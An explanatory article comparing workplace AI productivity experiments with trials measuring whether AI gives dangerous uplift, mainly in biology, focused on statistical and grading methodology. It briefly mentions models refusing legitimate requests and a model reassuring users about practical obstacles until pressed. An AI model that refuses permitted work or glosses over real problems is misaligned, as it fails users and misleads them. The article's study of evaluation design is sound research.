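# Lessons from Workplace AI Experiments for Trials of Dangerous AI Uplift

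## What the two kinds of trial measure and where they differ

An uplift trial is a randomised experiment that measures whether access to an AI system makes people better at something that could lead to serious harm. Researchers give one group of volunteers the AI and another group ordinary tools, usually internet search, then compare how well the two groups do the same task. The uplift is the change in performance that the AI causes. Many of these trials concern biology, because AI companies and governments fear that a chatbot could guide a beginner through laboratory work that most people use for medicine but a few could use to make weapons.

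Since 2023, economists have studied a less dangerous version of the question by giving AI tools to randomly chosen writers, programmers and consultants and measuring how fast, how much and how well they work. Studies like these, of people doing real or realistic paid work, are called workplace field experiments. They have not produced a clear answer. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) reviewed 48 publications on AI in software engineering and its teaching, and found contradictory evidence about both the size and the direction of the effect on productivity. Some of that disagreement reflects real differences between jobs, but some probably comes from how researchers designed the trials. Uplift trials can repeat the same design mistakes, with more serious consequences.

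People who decide whether and how to release AI models increasingly cite uplift trials, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Anthropic lists these trials among its sources of evidence in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the model, though it may skip them for models that do not advance the state of the art.

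### The main trials

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) gave professionals ChatGPT for short writing tasks. Two papers studied GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) gave all participants the same exercise, while *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) followed employees through their normal jobs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker and colleagues, 2025) studied veteran programmers working on their own projects. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support staff. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues) asked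 consultants to do data science outside their skills.

Early uplift trials were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which RAND, a US research institute, gave 15 teams either internet search alone or search plus a chatbot from the summer of 2023. The paper's own study, by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, is far larger. Its participants wrote plans from the point of view of a fictional attacker, and experts graded the plans. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the research group Active Site had beginners spend a summer in a working laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), beginners worked at a computer instead. Anthropic asked trained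 biologists to write a laboratory plan, and reported the exercise in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Trial | Who took part | What they did | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workplace** | | | |
| Noy and Zhang | 453 college-educated professionals | Writing tasks typical of their occupations | Two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes |
| Peng and colleagues | 95 programmers | Built one small web server | One task |
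| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 programmers at three companies | Their normal work | Months |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experienced programmers | 246 tasks in projects they knew well | About two hours a task |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 customer-support agents | Answered customers by chat | Months |
| Wiles and colleagues | 573 consultants | Data-science problems | Three set tasks |
| **Uplift** | | | |
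| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with at most two weeks' relevant laboratory experience | Five hands-on laboratory tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Biology questions and design problems on a computer | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Anthropic | PhD-level biologists without weapons expertise, 6 to 12 per group | A written laboratory plan | 16 hours over three days |
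| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little or no training in the field | A written plan for a fictional attacker | One or two planning days |

Two of these studies were not fully randomised. Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied mainly on a software company giving the assistant to different staff at different times. Zhang and colleagues randomised 47 of their 57 participants, while the other ten alternated between working with and without AI, task by task, on a fixed schedule.

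### Two results per person, one of them unseen

For one person doing one task, let Y(1) be the result they would get with AI and Y(0) the result they would get without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Y might be minutes taken, a grade, or 1 for success and 0 for failure. The person's uplift is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because the person either had the AI or did not.

Testing the same person twice does not solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues had some participants write a plan without AI on the first day and revise it with AI on the second, and counted the rise in the grade as "revisionist" uplift. But the study had no group that revised its plans without AI, which would have supplied Y(0). A second day's work would presumably improve most plans, so the rise combines the effect of the model with the effect of the extra day.

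Randomisation gives up on the individual and recovers the average. If a coin toss decides who gets the AI, the resulting groups (called arms) differ only by luck in talent, motivation and everything else, whether or not anyone thought to measure it. The mean result in the AI arm then estimates the mean of Y(1) across all participants, and the mean in the control arm estimates the mean of Y(0). Writing E for the average over participants:

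average effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Luck affects the results less when the arms are larger, but it can still affect them a good deal when the control arm has six people, as in Anthropic's exercise. Researchers also have to compare everyone randomly assigned to one arm with everyone assigned to the other, including people who had the AI and ignored it, because those who choose to use it heavily may be different to begin with. The resulting figure, the intention-to-treat effect, is the effect of having access to the AI.

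When Y is success or failure, the averages are success rates, and the difference between them can hide effects on individuals. Some people would succeed with or without AI, and some would fail either way. Others would succeed only with AI, and a last group would succeed only without it, because the AI misled them or took up their time. The first two groups don't affect the difference, so the average effect equals the share of people who succeed only with AI minus the share who succeed only without it. If each share is 8%, the trial shows no average effect. That is a reasonable summary for an employer, because output has not changed. It is less reassuring for someone worried about misuse, because people the AI hindered can learn to put it aside, while those it helped keep their gain. AI could plausibly hinder people, since Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently gave participants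 wrong answers in one of their five tasks.

### What has to hold

The arithmetic needs three assumptions, and Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, argue that AI puts unusual pressure on them. (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial.)

First, there must be one stable treatment. Y(1) has no fixed meaning if "with AI" means one thing in June and another in August. During the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI arm received OpenAI's GPT-5 on day 28 and a new Claude model on day 35. Everyone in the arm received them at the same time, so the comparison with the control arm is still valid, but it measures the effect of a changing set of models over one summer.

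One person's result also must not depend on which arm someone else is in. A programmer breaks this rule by showing a colleague in the control arm a trick learned from an AI assistant. Paskov and colleagues call this spillover, and use "contamination" for cases where people in the control arm use the forbidden AI, or something like it, themselves. Both usually make the AI look less helpful than it is.

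The last assumption, a well-defined alternative, is harder to meet than it sounds. "Without AI" has to describe something people would actually do. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, so any measured effect of Copilot is relative to autocomplete. In an uplift trial, the alternative might be a library, a search engine, or an older model that anyone can download. Gupta and colleagues gave their control arm a traditional search engine. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead assesses the danger of the company's new model relative to comparable open-weight models, whose files are free to download. Either comparison can give a correct figure, but the same AI used by the same people would probably show a smaller uplift over open-weight models than over a search engine.

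A trial can satisfy all three assumptions and still answer the wrong question. Methodologists sort the ways of going wrong into kinds of validity, of which Paskov and colleagues use three:

- Construct validity is the match between what researchers measure and the idea it stands for. A written laboratory plan stands in for the ability to carry the work out, and Anthropic warns that a significant gap would remain even if the plan earned a perfect score.
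- Internal validity is whether the difference between the arms has the cause that the researchers give it. A patient in the control arm of a drug trial can rarely get hold of the drug, one interviewee observed, whereas a participant who may only use the internet can open a chatbot.
- External validity is whether the effect holds for other people, settings and outcomes. Another interviewee wanted to learn about lawyers and recruited law students, because lawyers' time cost too much.

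The tradition behind this scheme includes a fourth kind of validity, statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether the data can support the inference. Paskov and colleagues leave it out because their interviewees were worried about other things. The omission looks unfortunate in hindsight. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, while the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was under way, and one of that trial's main difficulties was statistical. So few people in either arm completed the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Shen Zhou Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal co-authored both papers.

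### Four differences

The rules described so far apply to trials in both call centres and laboratories. The two kinds of trial differ in what researchers look for, whom they can study, what participants may do, and the consequences of a mistake.

A company considering a coding assistant cares about its average effect over thousands of ordinary tasks. A security official worries about single, long undertakings that mostly fail. Anthropic describes the processes it evaluates as demanding in both knowledge and skill, "prone to failure", and often full of bottlenecks. Help with nine steps out of ten is very valuable if the steps are separate jobs, but may be worthless to someone stuck on the tenth. Hong and colleagues therefore chose whether a participant completed all three core tasks as their primary endpoint, the outcome that researchers name in advance as decisive. In one of its exercises,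 Anthropic moved further from the average and said beforehand that a single participant with a credible and substantially AI-assisted plan would count as a notable result. The most successful worker's results would be poor evidence about a whole workforce, but the rule makes sense when a single success is the danger.

The second difference is that uplift researchers cannot recruit actual attackers. Cui and colleagues could study employees of companies that were themselves trying out Copilot, but uplift researchers must rely on students, professionals or domain experts. Paskov and colleagues note that these participants' motives and constraints differ systematically from an attacker's. Workplace researchers have a milder version of this problem when they cannot afford to recruit lawyers, but a larger budget would fix that. Gupta and colleagues tried to narrow the gap in two ways. For three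 of their four fields, they accepted only people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. They also gave each participant about a page on the fictional attacker's life and motives. The entry rule probably helps more than the page, because researchers can match an attacker's coursework fairly well but would find it much harder to match the persistence of someone who intends to carry out an attack.

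It is also unclear which attacker a trial should imitate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) separates lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states. It suggests that states may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms. Anthropic has one risk threshold for people with a basic technical background and another for well-resourced teams that lack a rare specialist. These correspond roughly to novice uplift, for people without training in the field, and expert uplift, for people with it. METR (2026), a research organisation whose staff helped run the laboratory trial, says that the trial directly addressed only the threat from untrained people doing laboratory work, and that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to set up.

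The two kinds of trial also differ in the tasks participants do. Programmers in a workplace experiment write programs, but participants in an uplift trial are not allowed to carry out the act being studied. Gupta and colleagues call this artificiality "an irreducible property" of the research. Participants can instead write a plan for experts to grade, or do harmless physical work that needs similar skills, called a proxy task. Hong and colleagues used a proxy task, but they still had to supply the laboratory and materials and split the workflow into separate pieces. Their result therefore concerns bench skills and doesn't show whether a beginner could have set up the laboratory or combined the pieces into a complete workflow.

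Nobody can check the substitute measure against the outcome it stands for. An employer who suspects that lines of code are a poor measure of a programmer can wait and see how the product does, but Gupta and colleagues will never learn whether the plans with high grades would have worked. They based one of their criteria on the record of past attempts by real attackers, which helps to establish what success rate would be worrying but does not show that an expert's estimate of success predicts actual success.

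The fourth difference concerns the price of error. Suppose that restricting a model that turns out to be harmless costs c, and that failing to restrict one that gives dangerous uplift costs L. If the probability of dangerous uplift is p, restricting is the cheaper bet when pL > (1 − p)c, or, rearranged, when

p > c / (c + L)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is one half. If missing a danger is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is one in a hundred. Researchers commonly guard more against false alarms, accepting a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect that does not exist and a 20 per cent chance of missing one that does. That is reasonable in a study of office writing. Hong and colleagues planned for a 10 per cent chance of missing an effect of the size they expected.

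How much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm depends on how the model is released. METR argues that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers if a later trial finds a problem, so a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. That argument fails for a model that people have already downloaded. False alarms also do harm. METR mentions models that refuse legitimate scientific questions, and Paskov and colleagues warn of needlessly burdensome obligations. These arguments don't give a value for L/c, but they do mean that "no significant effect" is much less reassuring in a trial concerning weapons than in one concerning office work.

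### What practitioners say goes wrong

The fullest account of how such trials go in practice is *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a RAND-led interview study by Paskov and colleagues, first released in March 2026. The team found candidates through published studies and interviewees' suggestions, and approached 53 people. Sixteen agreed to interviews, which lasted between 30 and 70 minutes. Two team members coded every transcript independently, then grouped their findings into themes.

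The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised, with samples from under 20 to nearly 5,000 people and a median of 110. Seven were at least partly about worst-case misuse, and the rest covered fields such as software, medicine and the social sciences, so the interviews include both kinds of trial. Three of the 16 studies will probably never be published, so a literature search would miss them. But 14 of the 16 interviewees worked at US institutions and only one at an AI company, although companies run many of the trials that matter most for release decisions.

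The paper identifies nine challenges and rates how far each one stems from the nature of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An "intensified" challenge is an old problem that AI makes more frequent or severe but that standard remedies largely handle. A "transformed" challenge is an old problem for which the standard remedies fall short. A "native" challenge has little or no precedent in earlier trials.

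| Challenge | Validity at risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a wide field of possible actions with a few constrained tasks | Construct | Intensified |
| Choosing a control condition when AI is built into everyday tools | Construct | Transformed |
| Recruiting the right people | External | Intensified |
| Uneven and changing skill with AI | Internal, external | Transformed |
| Keeping the AI the same throughout the trial | Construct, internal | Native |
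| Spillovers and contamination | Internal | Transformed |
| Participants' expectations of AI | Internal, external | Transformed |
| Documenting methods under commercial or security secrecy | External | Intensified |
| Interpreting results across models and over time | External | Intensified |

The only challenge to receive the top rating was that a provider can change a model during a trial without telling anyone, whereas a drug's composition stays the same. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study described a model that began refusing requests it had previously accepted, although its name had not changed, and there was no way to return to the old version.

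Paskov and colleagues describe the ratings as their own judgement, and readers could easily mistake them for a ranking of seriousness. The ratings are roughly right for workplace studies but nearly reversed for uplift trials. Recruitment and task design both get the lowest rating, which by definition means that standard remedies remain largely adequate, even though uplift trials lack real attackers and the act itself is forbidden. Yet the same paper says that the populations of greatest interest are often "not directly recruitable at all". The remedies it lists for recruitment are natural experiments during product launches, AI-simulated participants, and statistical adjustment after the fact. An employer could use all three, but it is hard to see how a researcher could use any of them to learn what a determined attacker could do.

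## Speed, quality and the choice of outcome

Researchers have to decide what counts as doing better before they recruit anyone for a trial. AI makes this harder because people can use its help to save time or to improve their work. If researchers measure only time, a writer who uses AI to finish a worse text early counts as a success, while one who spends the saved time improving the draft appears to have gained nothing from AI.

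AI changes the quality of work someone can produce in a given time, but participants usually choose how long to work. Researchers can fix the time and compare quality, or fix the quality and compare times. If they let participants choose how long to work, they need to report both time and quality.

### Fixing the time or fixing the quality

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang mostly let participants choose how to balance speed and quality. Every participant wrote one piece without AI and then a second, for which half could use ChatGPT. On the second piece, the control group took 27 minutes on average and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less. Experienced professionals from the same occupation graded the pieces from 1 to 7 without knowing which group had written them, and ChatGPT raised the grades by 0.45 standard deviations.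 The paper's headline figures are 40 per cent less time and 18 per cent higher quality, so the time saving did not reduce quality.

Noy and Zhang also had a fifth of participants work for exactly 15 minutes. With ChatGPT, grades in that group were 0.33 standard deviations higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that ChatGPT improves writing when effort stays the same is therefore weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

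The grades were also fairly noisy. Three people marked each piece, and their marks had an average correlation of 0.44. By the usual formula, the average of three such marks has a reliability of 3 × 0.44 / (1 + 2 × 0.44), or about 0.70, so about 30 per cent of the variation in the averages comes from disagreement between graders. A more serious problem is that the tasks did not require precise factual accuracy. Noy and Zhang explain that checking facts in open-ended research tasks would have exceeded their grading budget. ChatGPT was unreliable on facts in early 2023, so the experiment did not measure the aspect of quality that ChatGPT was most likely to harm.

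*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) instead held quality fixed and measured completion time. Each programmer had to build a small web server, and the clock stopped when a version first passed twelve automatic tests. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a saving of 55.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 21 to 89 per cent).

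Requiring every server to pass the same tests makes the times comparable, but servers that pass can still differ in security or in how easily another programmer could change them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine code quality. Participants also had little reason to care about it, since their pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

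The average times also leave out everyone who never passed. The success rate was 7 percentage points higher with Copilot, but the confidence interval ran from 11 points lower to 25 points higher. If Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish, their slow times raise the Copilot group's average, while similar people in the control group are left out, so the true time saving is larger than the reported one. If Copilot led some people to give up, the reported saving could instead be too large. This problem would be much worse in an uplift trial that timed only successful participants, because so few participants succeed.

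*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain than Peng and colleagues did. The field experiment by Cui and colleagues found a gain roughly half as large. These results don't show what happens to the code afterwards, which takes months of observation to learn.

### Cursor in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for delayed drawbacks of AI use in open-source software, where a project's full history is public. The team studied Cursor, a code editor whose AI can change many files at once and run commands to test its work. Projects that use Cursor often store a settings file for it alongside their code, and the file's date shows roughly when they adopted it. The team found 806 such projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024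 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such file.

Nobody assigned Cursor at random, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. In its simplest form:

effect = (change in adopting projects) − (change in comparison projects over the same months)

The subtraction removes permanent differences between projects and anything that affects all of them at once, such as a holiday. It assumes the two groups would have followed parallel paths without Cursor. They did so in the months before adoption, which makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it.

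In the first month, adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. Commits, the batches of changes that programmers save to a project, rose by 55 per cent. The rise in commits shrank to 14.5 per cent in the second month, and after that the gain in speed disappeared. The effect on code quality lasted longer. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30 per cent on average, and a score for how hard the code is to understand rose by 42 per cent.

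Much of that deterioration came from having more code. Once He and colleagues allowed for the size of each project, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, though the code was still about 9 per cent more complex than in comparable projects. They estimate that complexity slows later work, but that it would have to rise by roughly 300 per cent to cancel the gain from Cursor. Poor code therefore cannot fully explain why the speed-up disappeared within two months. Some developers probably lost patience with the tool and stopped using it. A weakness of the complexity score is that it was designed for human-written code.

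*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, which write entire changes with little supervision. Agents increased commits by 28 to 38 per cent, whether or not a project's files included written instructions for its AI tools. Among projects whose first AI tool was an agent, code complexity rose by 53 per cent without such instructions and by 27 per cent with them. The instructions may have helped, or the teams that write them may be more careful. If the study had measured only speed, the two groups would have looked much the same.

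### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

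The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. It is harder to tell how much of this increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. The researchers' main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Some of their other methods give lower estimates. AI users and non-users shared the rest of the increase, and the data cannot show whether AI also caused that part.

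The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The added pull requests also contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes.

The extra output strained code review. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company expanded automatic review from about 19 per cent of pull requests before the change to 84 per cent after it. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent. People still approved about half of all pull requests without commenting.

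The evidence doesn't clearly show that the software got worse. Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were not followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage, since reversals miss defects that nobody has noticed yet. The company's chosen measure could not show whether quality fell, because it counts all merged changes equally, however carefully they were made.

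### When one error is enough

Uplift trials need to measure quality for the same reason, but quality affects value differently there than in workplace experiments. An employer can usually accept slightly worse work. A press release that deserves 5 out of 7 instead of 6 still goes out, and a program with some confusing code still runs. The value of the work falls roughly in line with its quality, so it makes sense to measure average quality.

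In a dangerous project, one bad enough mistake can make all the other steps worthless. Suppose there are n essential steps, and let xᵢ be 1 if a plan gets step i right and 0 if it does not. A rubric, which is a list of things that earn points, gives something like the average:

R = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Whether the plan works depends on the product:

S = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

In a ten-step task, a plan that gets three steps right has R = 0.3 and a plan that gets nine right has R = 0.9, but S is 0 for both. AI could therefore triple the average score in a trial without raising the chance of success above zero.

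Some ordinary work is equally unforgiving. In the Copilot experiment, a server that passed eleven of the twelve tests had still failed. And someone carrying out a dangerous project can go back and correct a step that went wrong, so getting nine steps right is better than getting three right, provided the person can find the mistake.

That condition matters because the software company had colleagues, automatic tests and customers to reveal that something was broken, whereas a person working in secret has few such checks. In red-team exercises with Claude Mythos 5.1, where testers deliberately looked for dangerous uses, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The model tended to reassure users about practical obstacles until someone pressed it. A user could therefore become more confident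 in a polished plan without being any closer to success.

### When speed matters

Employers pay for workers' time, so they nearly always gain something when a task takes less time. An attacker with a free year and no deadline gains very little from working faster, though speed matters more to one who is short of money or likely to be caught.

Suppose the authorities have a 5 per cent chance of discovering a project in any given month. A year-long project then has a 54 per cent chance (0.95¹²) of remaining undiscovered, and a six-month project has a 74 per cent chance, so halving the project's length makes its completion considerably more likely. Working faster can also leave time for more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 2 per cent, going from five attempts to ten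 raises that chance from about 10 to 18 per cent. If p is zero, neither more attempts nor an earlier finish makes success possible.

AI may also speed up a part of the project that was not holding it back. At the software company, developers wrote code faster, but the work then waited for reviewers. If planning takes a fifth of the time in a dangerous project and AI halves it, the project becomes only 10 per cent shorter. A trial in which people write plans cannot detect later delays in the laboratory.

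Estimated time savings can nonetheless be very large. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic describes an exercise in which teams of two used the model on a beneficial problem in plant disease. Expert graders estimated that what a team produced in two days would normally take 40 to 95 working days, but the card gives no measured comparison with teams that lacked the model. Still, Anthropic counted the exercise among its strongest evidence that the model was near the company's threshold for helping expert teams develop new weapons. It decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because of weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement, including a failure to see how errors compound over a long programme. Anthropic gave the model's persistent errors more weight than the large gain in speed, which seems right for a threshold that concerns whether a team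 can succeed at all.

When experts tested the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had them rate help and feasibility on separate scales, which kept apart two findings that a single rating would have combined. The median rating for help was 2 out of 4, a level that includes saving an expert meaningful time. Most testers could work with the model towards a plan with only narrow gaps, but closing those gaps still took substantial outside expertise.

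### Trials that score written plans

An average can be uninformative, as RAND's early exercise with 15 teams shows. RAND's 2024 report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, compared expert ratings of how workable the teams' plans were. On average, teams with one chatbot scored slightly lower than teams with internet search alone, and teams with another chatbot scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the plans that teams wrote with AI had major flaws.

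OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024) scored accuracy and completeness separately, each on a ten-point scale. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students took part. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than those without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41 points. OpenAI did not find a statistically significant effect.

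Even a significant increase would have been hard to interpret, because an extra 0.88 points might come from correcting several trivial slips or from removing the one mistake that would have ruined the project. Scoring accuracy separately from completeness does help, since a long answer can easily look complete without being right. But an average accuracy score still doesn't distinguish errors that would ruin the project from harmless ones.

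In a 2025 trial, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, according to *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. Outside graders have less reason than the company's own staff to be lenient towards its model. They can still be biased if they know which work came from the AI group, which is why Noy and Zhang hid that information. Hiding it is difficult because graders who have read enough chatbot prose may recognise the style.

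The trial in the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview used a more informative measure. Graders marked each biologist's laboratory plan on a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical-failure gates", places where a mistake would guarantee that the whole procedure failed. In its account, Anthropic does not identify the graders or say whether they knew who had used AI. A detailed rubric leaves less room for favouritism than an overall impression, but graders still have to decide whether a vague instruction counts as correct.

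Participants with Mythos Preview earned 64% of the available points on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but nobody in any group produced a complete plan. The Mythos Preview plans contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans that biologists wrote with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The best plan from each of these two groups had two critical failures, so by this count the newer model improved the average plan but not the best one.

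The ratio of 0.64 points to 0.37 points is 1.7, which readers could easily mistake for a finding that AI made success 1.7 times as likely. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, is undefined here because both rates were zero.

It is also unclear whether the points measured the biologists' work or the model's. When Mythos Preview did the task alone, with additional tools, its five plans averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists averaged with its help. Similarly, in Noy and Zhang's experiment, most participants who used ChatGPT submitted its text with little or no editing, and their grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output. Participants in a writing task can hand in the model's answer, so a high score need not mean that they could recognise a good plan or carry it out.

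A separate exercise in the same card came closer to a pass/fail test. Ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario, and several outside experts graded the results independently. They judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic describes no control group, so the graders had to estimate how much the model had contributed. Blinding would not have helped them, because every participant had used the AI.

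### Rubric scores, pass/fail outcomes and critical errors

Pass/fail outcomes match the danger most closely, but they provide very little information about each participant. If none of 12 people succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 22 per cent, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. A trial of that size cannot distinguish a harmless model from one that would enable a fifth of its users to succeed. Rubric scores can differ clearly between small groups, and they can rise from one model to the next before anyone succeeds, so they are useful as a warning. They also show which parts of the task people find difficult.

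However, a rubric gives points for whatever its designers thought to include, which may have little to do with success. On one of Anthropic's automated tests, in which the model answers without human participants, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.81 of Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps worth points on the rubric, and did not regard it as a real loss of ability. So adding detail can presumably raise a score without making a plan more workable. That would inflate measured uplift in particular, because chatbots produce detail so easily.

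Experts can correct for this by reading the plans as a whole, but their time is limited. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside critique of Anthropic's decision on chemical and biological (CB) risk, agrees that the model probably falls short of the higher threshold. But it objects that the decision depends too heavily on subjective ratings from a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten in some exercises, and warns that such grading may become impractical as models advance. The software company had a similar problem when AI produced more code than its reviewers could read.

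Expert grades can also be too coarse. In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, the same graders rated two teams that included specialists in plant disease and three teams of general microbiologists, all with access to the model. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic accepts the interpretation that the AI had largely made up for the missing expertise, but the result would have been the same if the graders could not detect expertise at all. Grading a few plans from specialists and generalists working without AI would have helped to separate these explanations.

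Counting critical errors keeps much of a rubric's detail and gives a score of zero a definite meaning. Extra length improves a plan's score only if it prevents a critical error. The count also gives a rough idea of how far a group is from success. If plans average m critical errors across 18 gates, and the gates are equally difficult and independent, the chance that a plan has none is (1 − m/18)¹⁸. The last column below applies this formula to Anthropic's figures.

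| Plans written with | Number of plans | Mean critical failures out of 18 | Implied chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial, over four days instead of three) | 10 | 5.6 | 0.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 | 0.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's benchmark for a notable result | – | below 1.8 | above 15% |

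The percentages are only illustrative. Some people are much better at the task than others, so real errors cluster, which makes flawless plans more common for a given average than the formula implies. But the table shows why a fall from 6.6 to 4.3 deserves attention even though both groups failed completely. It also suggests that Anthropic's benchmark is less strict than it may look, since a group could narrowly miss it and still include someone with a flawless plan. An average hides how critical errors are distributed across plans, so a trial should report how many plans in each arm had none, one or two.

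The accuracy of the count depends on the list of gates. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not physically test the biological designs from its evaluations of Mythos 5, so experts judged them on paper. In a different, automated test of Mythos 5.1, it warns that the scoring can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not. Such mistakes make little difference to an average over 96 points, but in a group of 12, wrongly clearing a single plan would raise the measured success rate from zero to 8 per cent.

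## Multi-step tasks, rare success and statistical power

When researchers count only complete successes, each participant gives them a single yes or no, sometimes after weeks of work. If only a handful of people in each arm succeed, two lucky participants can reverse the result. Workplace researchers usually have far more data. The software company that set out to double its output supplied about 245 pull requests per developer, and luck evens out over that many small outcomes.

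A trial's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. For rare outcomes, power depends mainly on how many people succeed. If *a* people succeed in one arm and *b* in the other, the standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). With four successes in one arm and five in the other, that is 0.67, so the true ratio could plausibly be almost four times higher or lower than the measured one. Adding a thousand participants who all fail would barely change the standard error.

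### A worked example with five steps

Suppose a project has five essential steps whose outcomes are independent. People complete each of the first four steps 60 per cent of the time without AI and 80 per cent of the time with it. They complete the fifth step only 5 per cent of the time, with or without AI.

without AI: 0.6⁴ × 0.05 = 0.0065

with AI: 0.8⁴ × 0.05 = 0.0205

Overall success rises from 0.65 to 2.0 per cent. The moderate improvement at each step multiplies across four steps, so the risk ratio is (0.8/0.6)⁴, or about 3.2. Among 1,000 people who tried the project, about 20 would succeed instead of six or seven.

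A trial with 75 people per arm would almost never detect this threefold increase. The control arm would average half a success and the AI arm one and a half, and there is a 13 per cent chance that nobody would succeed in either. The usual test for such small counts, Fisher's exact test, calculates how often luck alone would produce a split this uneven. For a significant result at the 5 per cent level, the AI arm would need at least five successes if the control arm had none, and more if it had any. About 1 per cent of such trials would produce a significant result. For a 90 per cent chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need more than 1,100 people per arm.

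If everyone instead attempted all five steps, even after failing one, the average participant would complete 2.45 steps without AI and 3.25 with it. A trial with 75 people per arm would almost certainly detect this difference.

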